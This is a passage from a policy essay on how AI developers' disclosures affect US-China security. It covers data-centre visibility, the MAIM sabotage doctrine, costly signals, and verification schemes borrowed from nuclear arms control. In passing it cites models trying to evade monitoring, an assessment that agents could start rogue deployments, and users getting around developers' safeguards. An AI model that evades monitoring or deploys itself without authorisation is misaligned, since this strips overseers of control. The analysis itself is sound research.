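| Which model the company trains there | Whether the company is keeping a particular promise | Which of many large buildings to hit | No |

Epoch AI works out the first two from satellite photographs, building permits and public statements. Cooling equipment is an especially good clue because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which must be removed from the building. An analyst who counts and measures the cooling units can estimate how much power the site can use. Dividing that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the cooling, gives the number of chips. A 300-megawatt site whose chips each need 1.5 kilowatts could hold about 200,000 of them.

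The method's weakness is that chips differ in efficiency. If the chips in that building need twice as much electricity for the same work, the site has the computing power of only 100,000 of the better chips. Anyone who compared an American site with a Chinese one by electricity alone would overrate whichever had the less efficient chips.

A private research group can make such estimates from public material. Intelligence agencies have sharper pictures and can also intercept communications, so a company that leaves a huge site out of its system card hides almost nothing from them. The sentence about Nevada in the invented card is harmful because it connects the company's strongest model to a particular building. A satellite can find the building but can't show that the model is inside, and the model's location is the one item in the table that outsiders can't work out for themselves.

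### The strikes in the Gulf

Data centres have already been attacked. In March 2026, in the first days of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. These data centres ran cloud services for ordinary customers and were not known to be used for training frontier models.

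Little is known about how Iran chose the data centres it attacked. Fars, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, described the attack in Bahrain as deliberate and linked it to the support such centres give to enemy military and intelligence work. This justification came after the attack and does not explain how the planners found the buildings or what other targets they had. Amazon tells customers which region holds their data but generally does not disclose its data centres' street addresses. Drones attacked them anyway, which suggests that withholding addresses gives little protection to a large building in a country within range.

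Iran's stated reason matters more for disclosure than the addresses do. If a government at war picks data centres to attack by what it thinks they do for the enemy's forces, announcing a military contract may put a company's buildings at greater risk than a map would. A credible statement that a site does no military work might protect it a little, though the attacking government has no strong reason to believe it.

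### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think rivals should be able to see and damage each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known case for this view. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers a state that watches a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control of the system, everyone may suffer. The watching state loses either way, so it has good reason to sabotage or attack the project before it gets that far. It could begin with covert hacking that spoils a training run, move on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Each great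 power can foresee that its rivals would stop a bid for dominance, so none has much reason to begin one. The paper calls this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, accepts the premise that imminent superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who isn't developing it. The harder question is whether the threat of sabotage would work as a nuclear threat does.

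A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but a saboteur has to act beforehand, against a project that grows gradually and looks much like ordinary commercial research. Nobody has agreed on the point at which such research becomes a bid for dominance. Satellites show construction, but a company could make the decisive advance by finding a better method in an existing building. Leaders might also strike at a project that would never have worked, as Karl Mueller warns.

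Sabotage may also achieve too little. Spoiling a training run sets a project back by weeks or months, and a state can keep copies of its weights in several places. To do lasting damage, a rival would have to attack repeatedly or bomb the territory of a nuclear power, and the leading state may doubt that the rival would dare. The threat also gives every state a reason to bury or scatter its computers, which would make its projects harder to watch. A supporter of MAIM can answer that digging takes years, that other states would see it, and that even a modest chance of losing a project worth many billions should make a government hesitate. That answer seems right for projects that need a vast new site, but it is much less convincing for others.

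Visibility can help or harm on this view, depending on what becomes visible. Let p be the watching state's estimate of the chance that its rival is about to seize a decisive lead, q the chance that sabotage would prevent it, L the loss if nobody does, and C the cost of trying, including retaliation. The state attacks when

p × q × L > C

If L is 100, C is 4 and q is 20%, the state attacks when p is above 20%. A state that knows very little about the rival's project and puts p at 30% would therefore attack even if the project is harmless. If it could see what the rival was doing, it might lower p to 5% for an ordinary project and raise it to 90% for a real dash. It would then attack only the dash, which is what Hendrycks and his co-authors want.

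If the watching state also learns exactly where the project is weakest, and q rises to 90%, the threshold falls to about 4.4% and the ordinary project at 5% becomes a target too. But a threatened attack with a 20% chance of working would not deter a determined government much, while one with a 90% chance would, so the details that make the threat effective against a dash also make an attack on a harmless project more tempting.

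On this view, disclosing facts about conduct therefore benefits both the watched state and the one watching, provided the watched state isn't planning a dash. Disclosing weak points risks the rival exploiting them. System cards and risk reports mostly contain facts about conduct, and a developer can leave out weak points without weakening the threat of sabotage, because the rival's spies will look for them anyway.

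American security reportedly keeps out criminals but not foreign governments, which is close to what MAIM requires. But a government that can get in to sabotage a model can also copy it. Copying the model gives the rival an alternative to attacking, which may be safer for everyone in a crisis, but two governments might then have a dangerous system instead of one.

In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites' locations every 1 January since 1992. The lists could help an attacker choose targets, but each government shares its own because the list defines which sites the other has promised not to attack. The United States and China could do the same for data centres. A blanket promise would give up the threat of attack on which MAIM depends, so supporters of MAIM would want an exception for any project that crosses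 an agreed limit. The two governments have not yet agreed even on what counts as a serious loss of control.

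## Whether a rival government believes what it is told

A rival can test most leaked facts for itself. A Chinese laboratory that reads about the self-written tasks in the invented system card can soon learn from a small experiment whether the method works, but no experiment can show whether the developer's promise not to supply armed forces is sincere. A disclosure can therefore leak just as much when a rival government doesn't believe it, without reassuring that government.

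### Why claims about one's own strength are suspect

Companies that sell AI gain when people think their models are strong and cheap to build. According to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests and that its models had cost far less to develop than those of the leading American laboratories. Customers and investors would welcome both claims, so a sceptical reader would discount them even if they were true. A company can also gain by making its models look weak. After the export controls on two of Anthropic's models, a developer might prefer its next model to score just below the level that worries officials.

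Governments also have reasons to mislead. They may hide a weapon to keep the advantage of surprise, or show off one that barely works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War navies. Soviet warships looked invincible because their designers crowded missiles and guns onto the decks in plain view. The American ships were better, but their designers put missiles inside the hull.

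The political scientists Green and Long study military capabilities that lose their value once an enemy understands them in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). In the 1960s, for example, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring gave this away, the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. In an earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), Green and Long describe the choices a government with such a secret has. If it keeps quiet, the capability deters nobody. If it announces the capability without proof, the enemy will probably not believe it, and if it offers proof, the enemy may find a countermeasure.

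Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when others could duplicate it and when the rival would struggle to respond. They think this may explain why the United States revealed its recordings of Soviet air-defence radio traffic after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The recordings were useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

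Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, ask when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. Using a formal model from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), they identify three situations. A much stronger state can reveal a weapon instead of sending ships or troops. When the two sides are about equal, a defender can reveal one to make a reckless opponent reconsider. A state whose forces have performed badly in another war can use a new weapon to repair its reputation, which is why Jensen and colleagues expected more such displays from Russia than from the United States.

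The purpose in all three situations is to deter. An official who is used to reading new technology this way may take a system card as a threat, especially if the company publishes it during a confrontation over Taiwan. Publishing on a fixed timetable would help, because the company could then show that it had not timed the card to coincide with the confrontation.

Even technical detail may be meant to mislead. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a state can reveal part of a capability so that its competitors spend money defending against something they only partly understand. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that American stealth aircraft worked, while feeding it false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had still seen no Soviet system that could counter them. AI disclosures that show safety but withhold methods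 look similar, because they also reveal results and hide the mechanism. A Chinese analyst who knows this history therefore has some reason to be suspicious of them.

A company can prove that its best model is at least as strong as it says by letting people watch the model work, but even an honest company can't prove this way that it has nothing stronger. The upper limit of its capability is harder to prove, and a government that fears falling behind cares about that limit most.

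### What a rival can infer from silence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that companies will disclose information without being forced to. The argument applies when publishing costs almost nothing, readers can check whatever a company publishes, and everyone knows that the company has the information.

Suppose five developers count how often their models try to evade monitoring per 1,000 sessions. The counts are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a foreign government knows these counts but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, it assumes the average, 30, for each of them. The developers with 10 and 20 can improve their reputations by publishing, so they do. The average among the other three is then 40, so the developer with 30 publishes too. That raises the average for the remaining two to 45, so the developer with 40 also publishes. Everyone can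 then infer that the one developer who hasn't published has a count of 50.

The argument fails when developers can have a legitimate reason for silence. Suppose there are ten developers, two with each count (10, 20, 30, 40 and 50), and the government has forbidden one of each pair to publish for reasons of national security, but outsiders don't know which ones. Among the five that are free to publish, those with 10, 20 and 30 do so. Those with 40 and 50 stay silent, and outsiders can't distinguish them from the five that are forbidden to publish. The seven silent developers have an average count of about 34, so a developer with 40 or 50 would look worse if it published. A foreign government can therefore conclude very little from any developer's silence.

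In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to disclose its shipbuilders' input costs on the grounds that competitors would benefit. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson point out in *Secrets in Global Governance* that the EU could not tell whether South Korea was hiding evidence of wrongdoing or protecting real secrets.

If an AI company stops publishing its models' hacking scores, readers may not know what kind of bad news to suspect. A high score is good news for a company that sells the model to network defenders but bad news for a rival state, so the latest model may be disappointing, or it may be so strong that the American government wants to keep it from China.

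The argument would hold again if someone verified the developers' reasons for staying silent. If a trusted outsider confirmed which five of the ten developers were under a secrecy order, the silence of the other five would again show that they had something to hide. SB 53 requires companies to justify their redactions, but a foreign government cannot check those justifications.

### Promises that cost something

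A promise is easier to believe if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. They call such an attack trampling. They want to prevent a frightened rival from attacking first, which would badly harm the United States even if it won.

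They consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the state pays and whether good behaviour saves it money.

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
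| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis | An aggressive state will also pay |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | An aggressive state will also pay |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it behaves as promised | A deposit that it loses if it attacks | The deposit may be too small |

The troops and the base are standard examples of how states show that they are willing to fight. Showing restraint is harder, as invented numbers in Patell and Guest's model illustrate. Suppose a war now would cost each side 20, and dominating the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would both avoid the war and gain dominance. An aggressive government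 would therefore pay any sum that a restrained one would, so paying does not show that a government is restrained.

A penalty for breaking the promise can work where a fixed payment can't. If the American government faced a penalty of at least 100 for trampling the rival, even an aggressive government would have no reason to do it, and the rival wouldn't need to know which kind of government it faced. But a penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

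Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips, as a deposit, in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to fight the rival and the host at the same time. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the proposal is far outside normal policy.

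Their model assumes that both kinds of government give up the same amount by sending a signal, which isn't always true. An attacker can use a flaw in widely used software only until someone fixes it. By reporting the flaws that Mythos found, Anthropic gave up something an attacker would have wanted to keep, whereas a defender loses nothing by reporting them. A Chinese official could reasonably treat the repairs as better evidence of a defensive purpose than any statement from the company. But the evidence is incomplete, because someone who reported a thousand flaws could still keep the ten most useful ones secret.

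### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest see two obstacles to any promise about future AI. One, the power shift problem, is that the AI itself may make the penalty for breaking the promise trivial. Losing chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be serious for the United States today, but perhaps not once AI had multiplied its economy. Other states would also then have less power to punish it. One speculative answer is to deposit things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

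The type shift problem is that a government may change. New leaders may not share the old ones' intentions, and the same leaders may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains the power to trample its rival. Let c be what it would cost the rival to fight now and V what the rival would lose if trampled. The rival holds back only if

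p ≤ c / V

If the rival expects a loss of 20 from fighting now and a loss of 200 from being overpowered later, it will tolerate a risk of up to 10% of being overpowered. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the American government turns aggressive. The cumulative risk is just under 10% after two years and about 14% after three, so an American promise is enough to justify waiting two years but not three. Continuing talks can help, because each new set of officials can repeat the assurance and the rival can watch for a change of tone.

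### Making an attack impossible

A state could also remove its ability to attack. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees, and think they would completely reassure a rival that was sure they were in place. For example, the United States could build only AI systems that lack the skills for trampling, or that refuse to help anyone with it. It could also build weapons that work only in response to an attack, or missiles that disable themselves when they enter a rival's airspace.

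None of this is close to dependable. Users still get AI systems to do things the developers tried to prevent. A system that can't design a weapon may still speed up the research that leads to one, or help build a successor without the same limits. The rival would also have to be confident that no secret system existed, and that the missiles with built-in limits were a large enough part of the American arsenal.

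More modest steps are available now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how they want a model to behave. The passage would have some value as a signal even if it were easy to remove later. Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but it would need to word the requirement so that it covers attacks by AI systems. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

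Steps like these can leak information too. Patell and Guest warn that new oversight rules for secret AI weapons could suggest to rivals that such weapons are on the way.

### When partial reassurance is enough

In their analysis, reassurance is easier when the rival is unsure what will happen. A Chinese official may doubt that AI can make any country so dominant, that the United States is on course to get there, or that it would then trample China. Suppose the official puts these chances at 60%, 50% and 50%. Multiplied together, they give a 15% chance of disaster, which is above the 10% limit in the earlier example. If American promises and safeguards reduce the last figure to 30%, the total falls to 9% and China has no reason to attack, even though the official still has substantial doubts about American intentions. If the official were certain that the United States would become dominant,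 the same measures would have to reduce that figure to 10%.

Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect any American advantage to be temporary. In that case, the promise only has to hold until the rival catches up.

The same calculation shows how a disclosure can defeat its own purpose. Suppose a company announces convincing limits on military use in the same document as a startling test score. The limits lower the official's estimate of the chance that the United States would trample China from 50% to 40%, but the score raises the estimated chance that it will become dominant from 50% to 80%. The total rises from 15% to about 19%.

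### What a foreign government can conclude from each kind of disclosure

A government can more easily reassure a rival that its AI won't escape control than that it won't use the AI to attack, because even an aggressive government wants to control its own AI. A careful company also has less to lose than a careless one from letting an inspector in, so inviting inspection is a believable sign of safety. But it can't show what a government will do with a safe and powerful system.

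A foreign government can't read a sealed filing, so it has to judge by what the regulator says and does in public. A reassuring statement is close to what game theorists call cheap talk, since the regulator gives up nothing by making it. The regulator's actions are better evidence. If it fined a leading American company or delayed a valuable model, it would be accepting a loss that a government bent on winning a race would prefer to avoid. Beijing could at least conclude that officials read the filings. The regulator's silence would also be more informative if it promised to announce every breach of a fixed threshold and had no right to withhold an announcement on security grounds.

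Full publication gives a foreign government much more to check. Inventing one impressive score is easy, but inventing years of code, failed experiments and internal arguments that all fit together would be very hard. A foreign government could therefore be fairly confident that the published research was real, but not that it was complete, which is why Plan A needs auditors in the data centres as well as open databases. Even a perfect record of research would not reveal the American government's intentions.

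Whether a rival government believes an assessor's summary depends on the assessor. METR's finding that agents at four companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments is easier to believe than a favorable finding would have been, because the companies had no reason to want it published. But METR is American and relies on the companies' goodwill. A Chinese official might accept that METR is honest and still suspect that the companies, or American intelligence agencies, hid the most important systems from it.

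### A trusted go-between

An international body might be easier for both sides to believe. Carnegie and Carson study how such bodies handle secrets that states and companies are afraid to publish. A government may have satellite photographs of another state's hidden nuclear site, for example, but publishing them would show that state what the satellites can see. If the government publishes only its conclusion, other countries have little reason to believe it, because the government usually has a stake in the outcome.

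Carnegie and Carson's solution is for the government to give the full evidence to an international body that can keep it secret. The body's experts compare the evidence with other sources, decide whether it is sound, and publish their conclusion without the details. Almost half of the international organisations in Carnegie and Carson's data have some procedure for handling confidential information.

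The tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia shows how protecting secrets can encourage states to share intelligence. When Germany released drone photographs, Serbian leaders learned that others could see the mass graves, and they went back to destroy the evidence. The United States was reluctant to hand over its own intelligence. The tribunal then adopted rules to protect confidential material, including more closed hearings, and American officials began to share what they knew. Their evidence helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2017) found that states also shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after it improved its protection of secrets.

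An AI body set up this way could receive the full version of a risk report from an American or Chinese developer, question the developer's staff and publish a verdict. Both governments would get a conclusion from someone other than their rival. But this arrangement fits AI less well in two respects.

States that give intelligence to these bodies are usually accusing someone else. Carnegie and Carson expect them to hold back whatever incriminates them or their friends, and nobody outside can tell what is missing. An AI developer would be reporting on itself, so a body that only received documents would see a flattering selection. The body would need the right to inspect, which is much harder to get governments to accept.

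Spying is also a greater danger. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expect a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its systems, but still find those systems useful because they keep everyone else out. With AI, the states most likely to break in include those the secrets must be kept from. The body would therefore have to leave training methods and model weights with the developers, examine them there, and take away only its notes.

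Even a body with a good reputation can lose a government's trust. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) describes the response when the IAEA, relying partly on intelligence from its member states, suggested in 2011 that Iran had done work on nuclear weapons. Russia objected that bad information could give the United States and its allies cover to interfere in places where Russia had interests. Iran's ambassador complained that Western countries wanted to use the agency to pry into other states' national security. States also often degrade sensitive photographs before handing them over, which makes them harder for the agency's experts to authenticate.

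The agency had gained some credibility in 2003, when its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, rejected intelligence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Carnegie and Carson argue that a record of rejecting faulty information reassures states that a body doesn't take accusations at face value. A new AI body would have no such record. Its first verdict against an American company might do more to convince Beijing than several in favour, and a verdict against a Chinese company might do the same for Washington.

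## Whether safety can be proved without revealing how a system works

An international body that examined AI models on the developers' premises and took away only its notes would still learn a lot, because an expert who watches a training run for a week can remember what was unusual about it. Developers would have less to fear from inspection if inspectors could check a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. Nuclear scientists have worked on this problem since the 1990s, because an inspector who confirms that a warhead is real must not learn how to build one.

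### Green lights and red lights

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had surplus weapons plutonium, and they considered placing some of it, including some in secret forms, under permanent monitoring by the IAEA. In *Verification Is Possible*, Mayhew (2021) describes how the two governments and the agency worked on how to do this from 1996 to 2002, in the Trilateral Initiative. They soon concluded that raw readings from ordinary instruments could reveal weapons secrets. Both governments had also promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help other countries build nuclear weapons, so showing such readings to international inspectors might have broken the treaty.

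Their solution was an information barrier, a device that makes a full measurement but shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. The owner puts a sealed container into a large box with radiation detectors inside. The equipment checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether it is weapons-grade, and whether there is more of it than an agreed minimum. Each check shows a green light for yes or a red light for no. Suppose the minimum is 2 kilograms and the container holds 3.7 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector sees three green lights and learns that the container holds more than 2 kilograms, but not the exact amount or its shape.

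The harder problem was getting both sides to trust the box. If the agency supplied it, the Americans or Russians would examine it for hidden recorders, using methods they would not disclose, and might never give it back. If they returned it, the agency would have to check it for tampering. If the owner of the plutonium supplied the box, inspectors would wonder whether the green light came on no matter what was inside. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the two governments lost interest before the work was finished. American and Russian scientists carried on and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but the governments never put the scheme into practice.

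*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a smaller, battery-powered version. The two countries built it from ordinary electronic parts so that inspectors could take modules away and check them, and it deleted its readings as soon as the light came on. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear power and Britain played the inspector. The hosts made the inspectors change clothes, hand over their phones and write in numbered notepads, which the hosts then read. Both prototypes worked, but the pretend bomb contained radioactive cobalt, so nobody had a real secret to protect or reason to cheat.

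*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, points out a weakness in even a trustworthy box. An owner who knows the threshold also knows exactly how much material it can remove without failing the test. If the minimum is 2 kilograms, the owner of a warhead containing 3.7 kilograms could remove 1.6 and still get a green light. Inspectors could catch this by comparing each warhead with a genuine one, but a detailed comparison normally requires more secret data.

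### The zero-knowledge warhead test

Glaser and his colleagues borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography to avoid recording secret data at all. Such a proof is a procedure for convincing a doubter that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

They explain it with marbles. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number, which is 7. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair, perhaps 52 each in one pair and 88 each in another. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that every pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If those buckets held 52 each, Bob now counts 59 in both. He can be fairly sure that the bags were equal, but he can't work out the 7 because he doesn't know how many marbles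 the buckets held before. If one bag had held only 6, Alice could have hidden the difference by putting an extra marble in one bucket beforehand, but there was only a one in ten chance that Bob would leave that pair uncounted.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, applied the idea to real weapons by using neutrons instead of marbles. A neutron source stands on one side of the warhead and a bank of detectors on the other. Fewer neutrons get through where the warhead is thick or dense, so the counts form a picture of its insides, much like an X-ray. The owner has to keep that picture secret. Before the inspection, and out of the inspector's sight, the owner therefore loads each detector with whatever count will bring its total to an agreed figure. Here is an invented example with three detectors and an agreed total of 100:

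| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons that pass through the genuine warhead | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Count that the owner loads beforehand | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Total after testing an identical warhead | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total after testing a fake that lets through 30, 80 and 45 | 100 | 120 | 100 |

If the warhead matches, every detector reads 100. The inspector could have predicted that before the test, so the result reveals nothing about the design.

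The owner might try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit the fake, with 70, 20 and 55. The owner therefore has to bring two loaded sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at the last minute which to use on the genuine warhead and which on the item under test. If only one set suits the fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will put that set behind the genuine warhead. The second detector would then read 120 behind the fake and 80 behind the genuine warhead. The owner has a 50% chance of getting away with this once, but only about a 3% chance of getting away with it five times in a row.

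Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) explain in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that the random scatter in the counts must not reveal anything either. Neutrons arrive at random, so a detector that should read 100 will usually read between about 90 and 110. If the owner loaded the first detector with exactly 70, only the 30 neutrons from the test would vary, and most readings would fall between about 95 and 105. After enough readings, an inspector could work out the 30 from the narrower scatter. The owner avoids this by loading the detectors with neutrons too, so that the 70 also varies at random.

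### A test with metal cubes

The 2014 results came from computer calculations. Philippe and his colleagues then tested the method at Princeton with real neutrons, but used 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel instead of a warhead. An aluminium hood hid the cubes, and seven detectors stood behind them. The detectors were full of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They contained no electronics, so the owner could not hack them and the inspector could not hide a recorder in them.

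The team compared a reference pattern of cubes with an identical pattern and with four fakes. It ran each comparison ten times and added up the results, with a target total of about 1,200 bubbles in each detector. The identical pattern gave readings scattered randomly around the target, as expected. The test clearly exposed the fake with cubes swapped from left to right, the one with an extra steel cube and the one with a steel cube missing. It was less decisive for the fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine item would produce a result that unusual a little over 1% of the time, so inspectors would probably want to repeat the test before accusing anyone.

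This is good evidence that the principle works, but a warhead is much more complicated than the few cubes tested. The team also used only one neutron energy, viewed the cubes from one direction and tested no nuclear material.

A panel of American weapons-laboratory experts had already found more basic problems in the 2014 proposal. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, point out that the test shows only that several objects are the same, so a set of empty containers would pass. Inspectors therefore need one warhead they already know to be genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a missile in service, and they have to guard it from then on.

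A failed test can also reveal secrets. When the objects don't match, the readings are no longer flat, and the inspector sees part of what the owner loaded. A slight misalignment could have the same effect even if the owner is honest. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show the exact loaded counts, and the inspector could subtract them from the agreed total to get the secret picture. Yet inspectors would want to see the equipment reject a fake at least once, to be sure that it works. Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the readings so that nobody can tell which detector produced which, but they were not sure that even this would be safe.

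A later experiment, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, hides the warhead's properties behind a filter of secret thickness. Inspectors can work out the combined mass of the warhead and the filter, which gives them an upper limit on the warhead's mass. A thick enough filter makes this limit too high to be useful. Many AI claims also set an upper limit, for example that a model's ability is below some level, but that limit is often what a rival wants to know.

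### Locks for a rival's weapons

A state may also want to share a safety device with a rival without revealing the weapon it protects. The standard example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from exploding unless someone enters a code. The United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It wanted Soviet weapons to have such locks because a Soviet officer acting without orders could have started a nuclear war. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962. The United States kept its own codes and warhead designs secret.

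For this case, Bucknall and colleagues draw on *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, which also examines China's request for similar help in the 1990s. The Clinton administration refused. By then the best American locks were much more complex and sat deep inside the warhead, so it was difficult to teach anyone to build one without discussing the warhead itself. Ding argues that a state can share a simple safety device as an idea, but a complex one requires long conversations between specialists, who need to trust each other and may reveal too much.

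The same is probably true of AI. A developer could explain in a paragraph that it runs a separate program to watch for attempts to switch off logging, and a competent rival could build its own. But if a safety technique depends on hundreds of small decisions during training, the developer's engineers might have to spend months teaching it to the rival's engineers, who would learn a lot about how the developer trains its models. Unfortunately, a rival is also more likely to have thought of the simple ideas already.

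RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from the same history. It says there is value in American and Chinese experts getting to know each other now, since this could make cooperation possible later. But it suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation and stick to subjects such as risk management and incident reporting.

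### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues are more willing to consider technical work. They compare four areas of AI safety and ask what could go wrong if rival states cooperated on each.

| Area | Could it help a rival build stronger AI? | Could it expose other secrets? | Could a partner do damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims | Usually not, because they only check what a developer has already claimed | Yes, if designing them requires details of chips or data-centre security | Yes, by hiding a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
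| Shared protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents | Hardly, if they record what both sides already know | Hardly, if they stay general | Not directly, though states may try to bend the rules in their own favour |
| Shared software and computing | Yes, because most of it is useful for any AI research | Sometimes, if it builds on existing national systems | Yes, through hidden backdoors or misuse of the computers |
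| Testing methods | Sometimes, because testers look for ways to get the best performance from a model | Yes for hacking or weapons, but not for false or biased answers | Little with a shared set of questions, more with joint tests of real models |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the easiest areas to share, though they don't advise against the other two. Verification is among the easiest despite two serious risks because the partners can limit both. The partners could develop the tools in public and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws. They could also agree in advance on what the tools may measure. The Open Skies Treaty set such limits for military observation flights by allowing only certified cameras and other sensors of a fixed resolution.

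The warning about testing methods matters for the US-China talks because Treasury Secretary Bessent expected the two countries to share ways of testing models before release. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to get its best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, could greatly improve its answers, and some developers now include that instruction in the standing prompts of their reasoning models. Two governments could safely agree on when to test a model and how to record the results, but they might want to keep secret their best techniques for drawing out hidden abilities.

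The same overlap between safety and performance complicates the proposal to publish alignment methods. Verification partly avoids this problem, because an inspector checking a model's behavior doesn't always need to know which technique produced it.

### Checking claims about training and testing

The least intrusive proposals are about computer chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes one in which an auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. However, this means the auditor can't tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work, so the test is most useful for chips that are supposed to be idle.

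*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that DeepSeek's R1 already exceeds about fourfold, and would require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would first check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, which reveals little about anyone's methods. They could eventually use tamper-resistant features on the chips to do this. Until engineers develop those features, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips, and the proposal lists leaks of sensitive information as a drawback. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues wrote that secure hardware for checking how chips are used was at an early stage.

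A checker could also test whether a developer's account of its training is true. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records the data used in between. The checker picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each and sees whether the result matches the next saved copy. If a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has lied about 100 of them, a checker who repeats 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false one.

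This takes a small fraction of the original computing, but the checker has to handle the weights and the data. To keep them secret, the developer would want the check run on a sealed computer that reports only a match or a mismatch. The computer would be another information barrier, and both sides would need to trust it. Chips also give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide a change among them.

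Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for a sealed computer. A developer would publish a digital fingerprint of its model's weights, as Anthropic did for unfixed software flaws. It would then prove mathematically that the model with that fingerprint achieved a certain score on a test or came from a certain training run. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights.

The obstacle is the amount of computing these proofs require. Marleau and colleagues note that such proofs can cover any computation, but that in 2015 even a fairly simple one could take hours or days. Cryptographers have since found much faster methods, and by 2023 some were experimenting with proofs about the training of AI models. But frontier models involve an enormous amount of computation. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the work it described, a developer could produce proofs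 for a few test answers but not for a training run that had occupied its largest data centre for three months.

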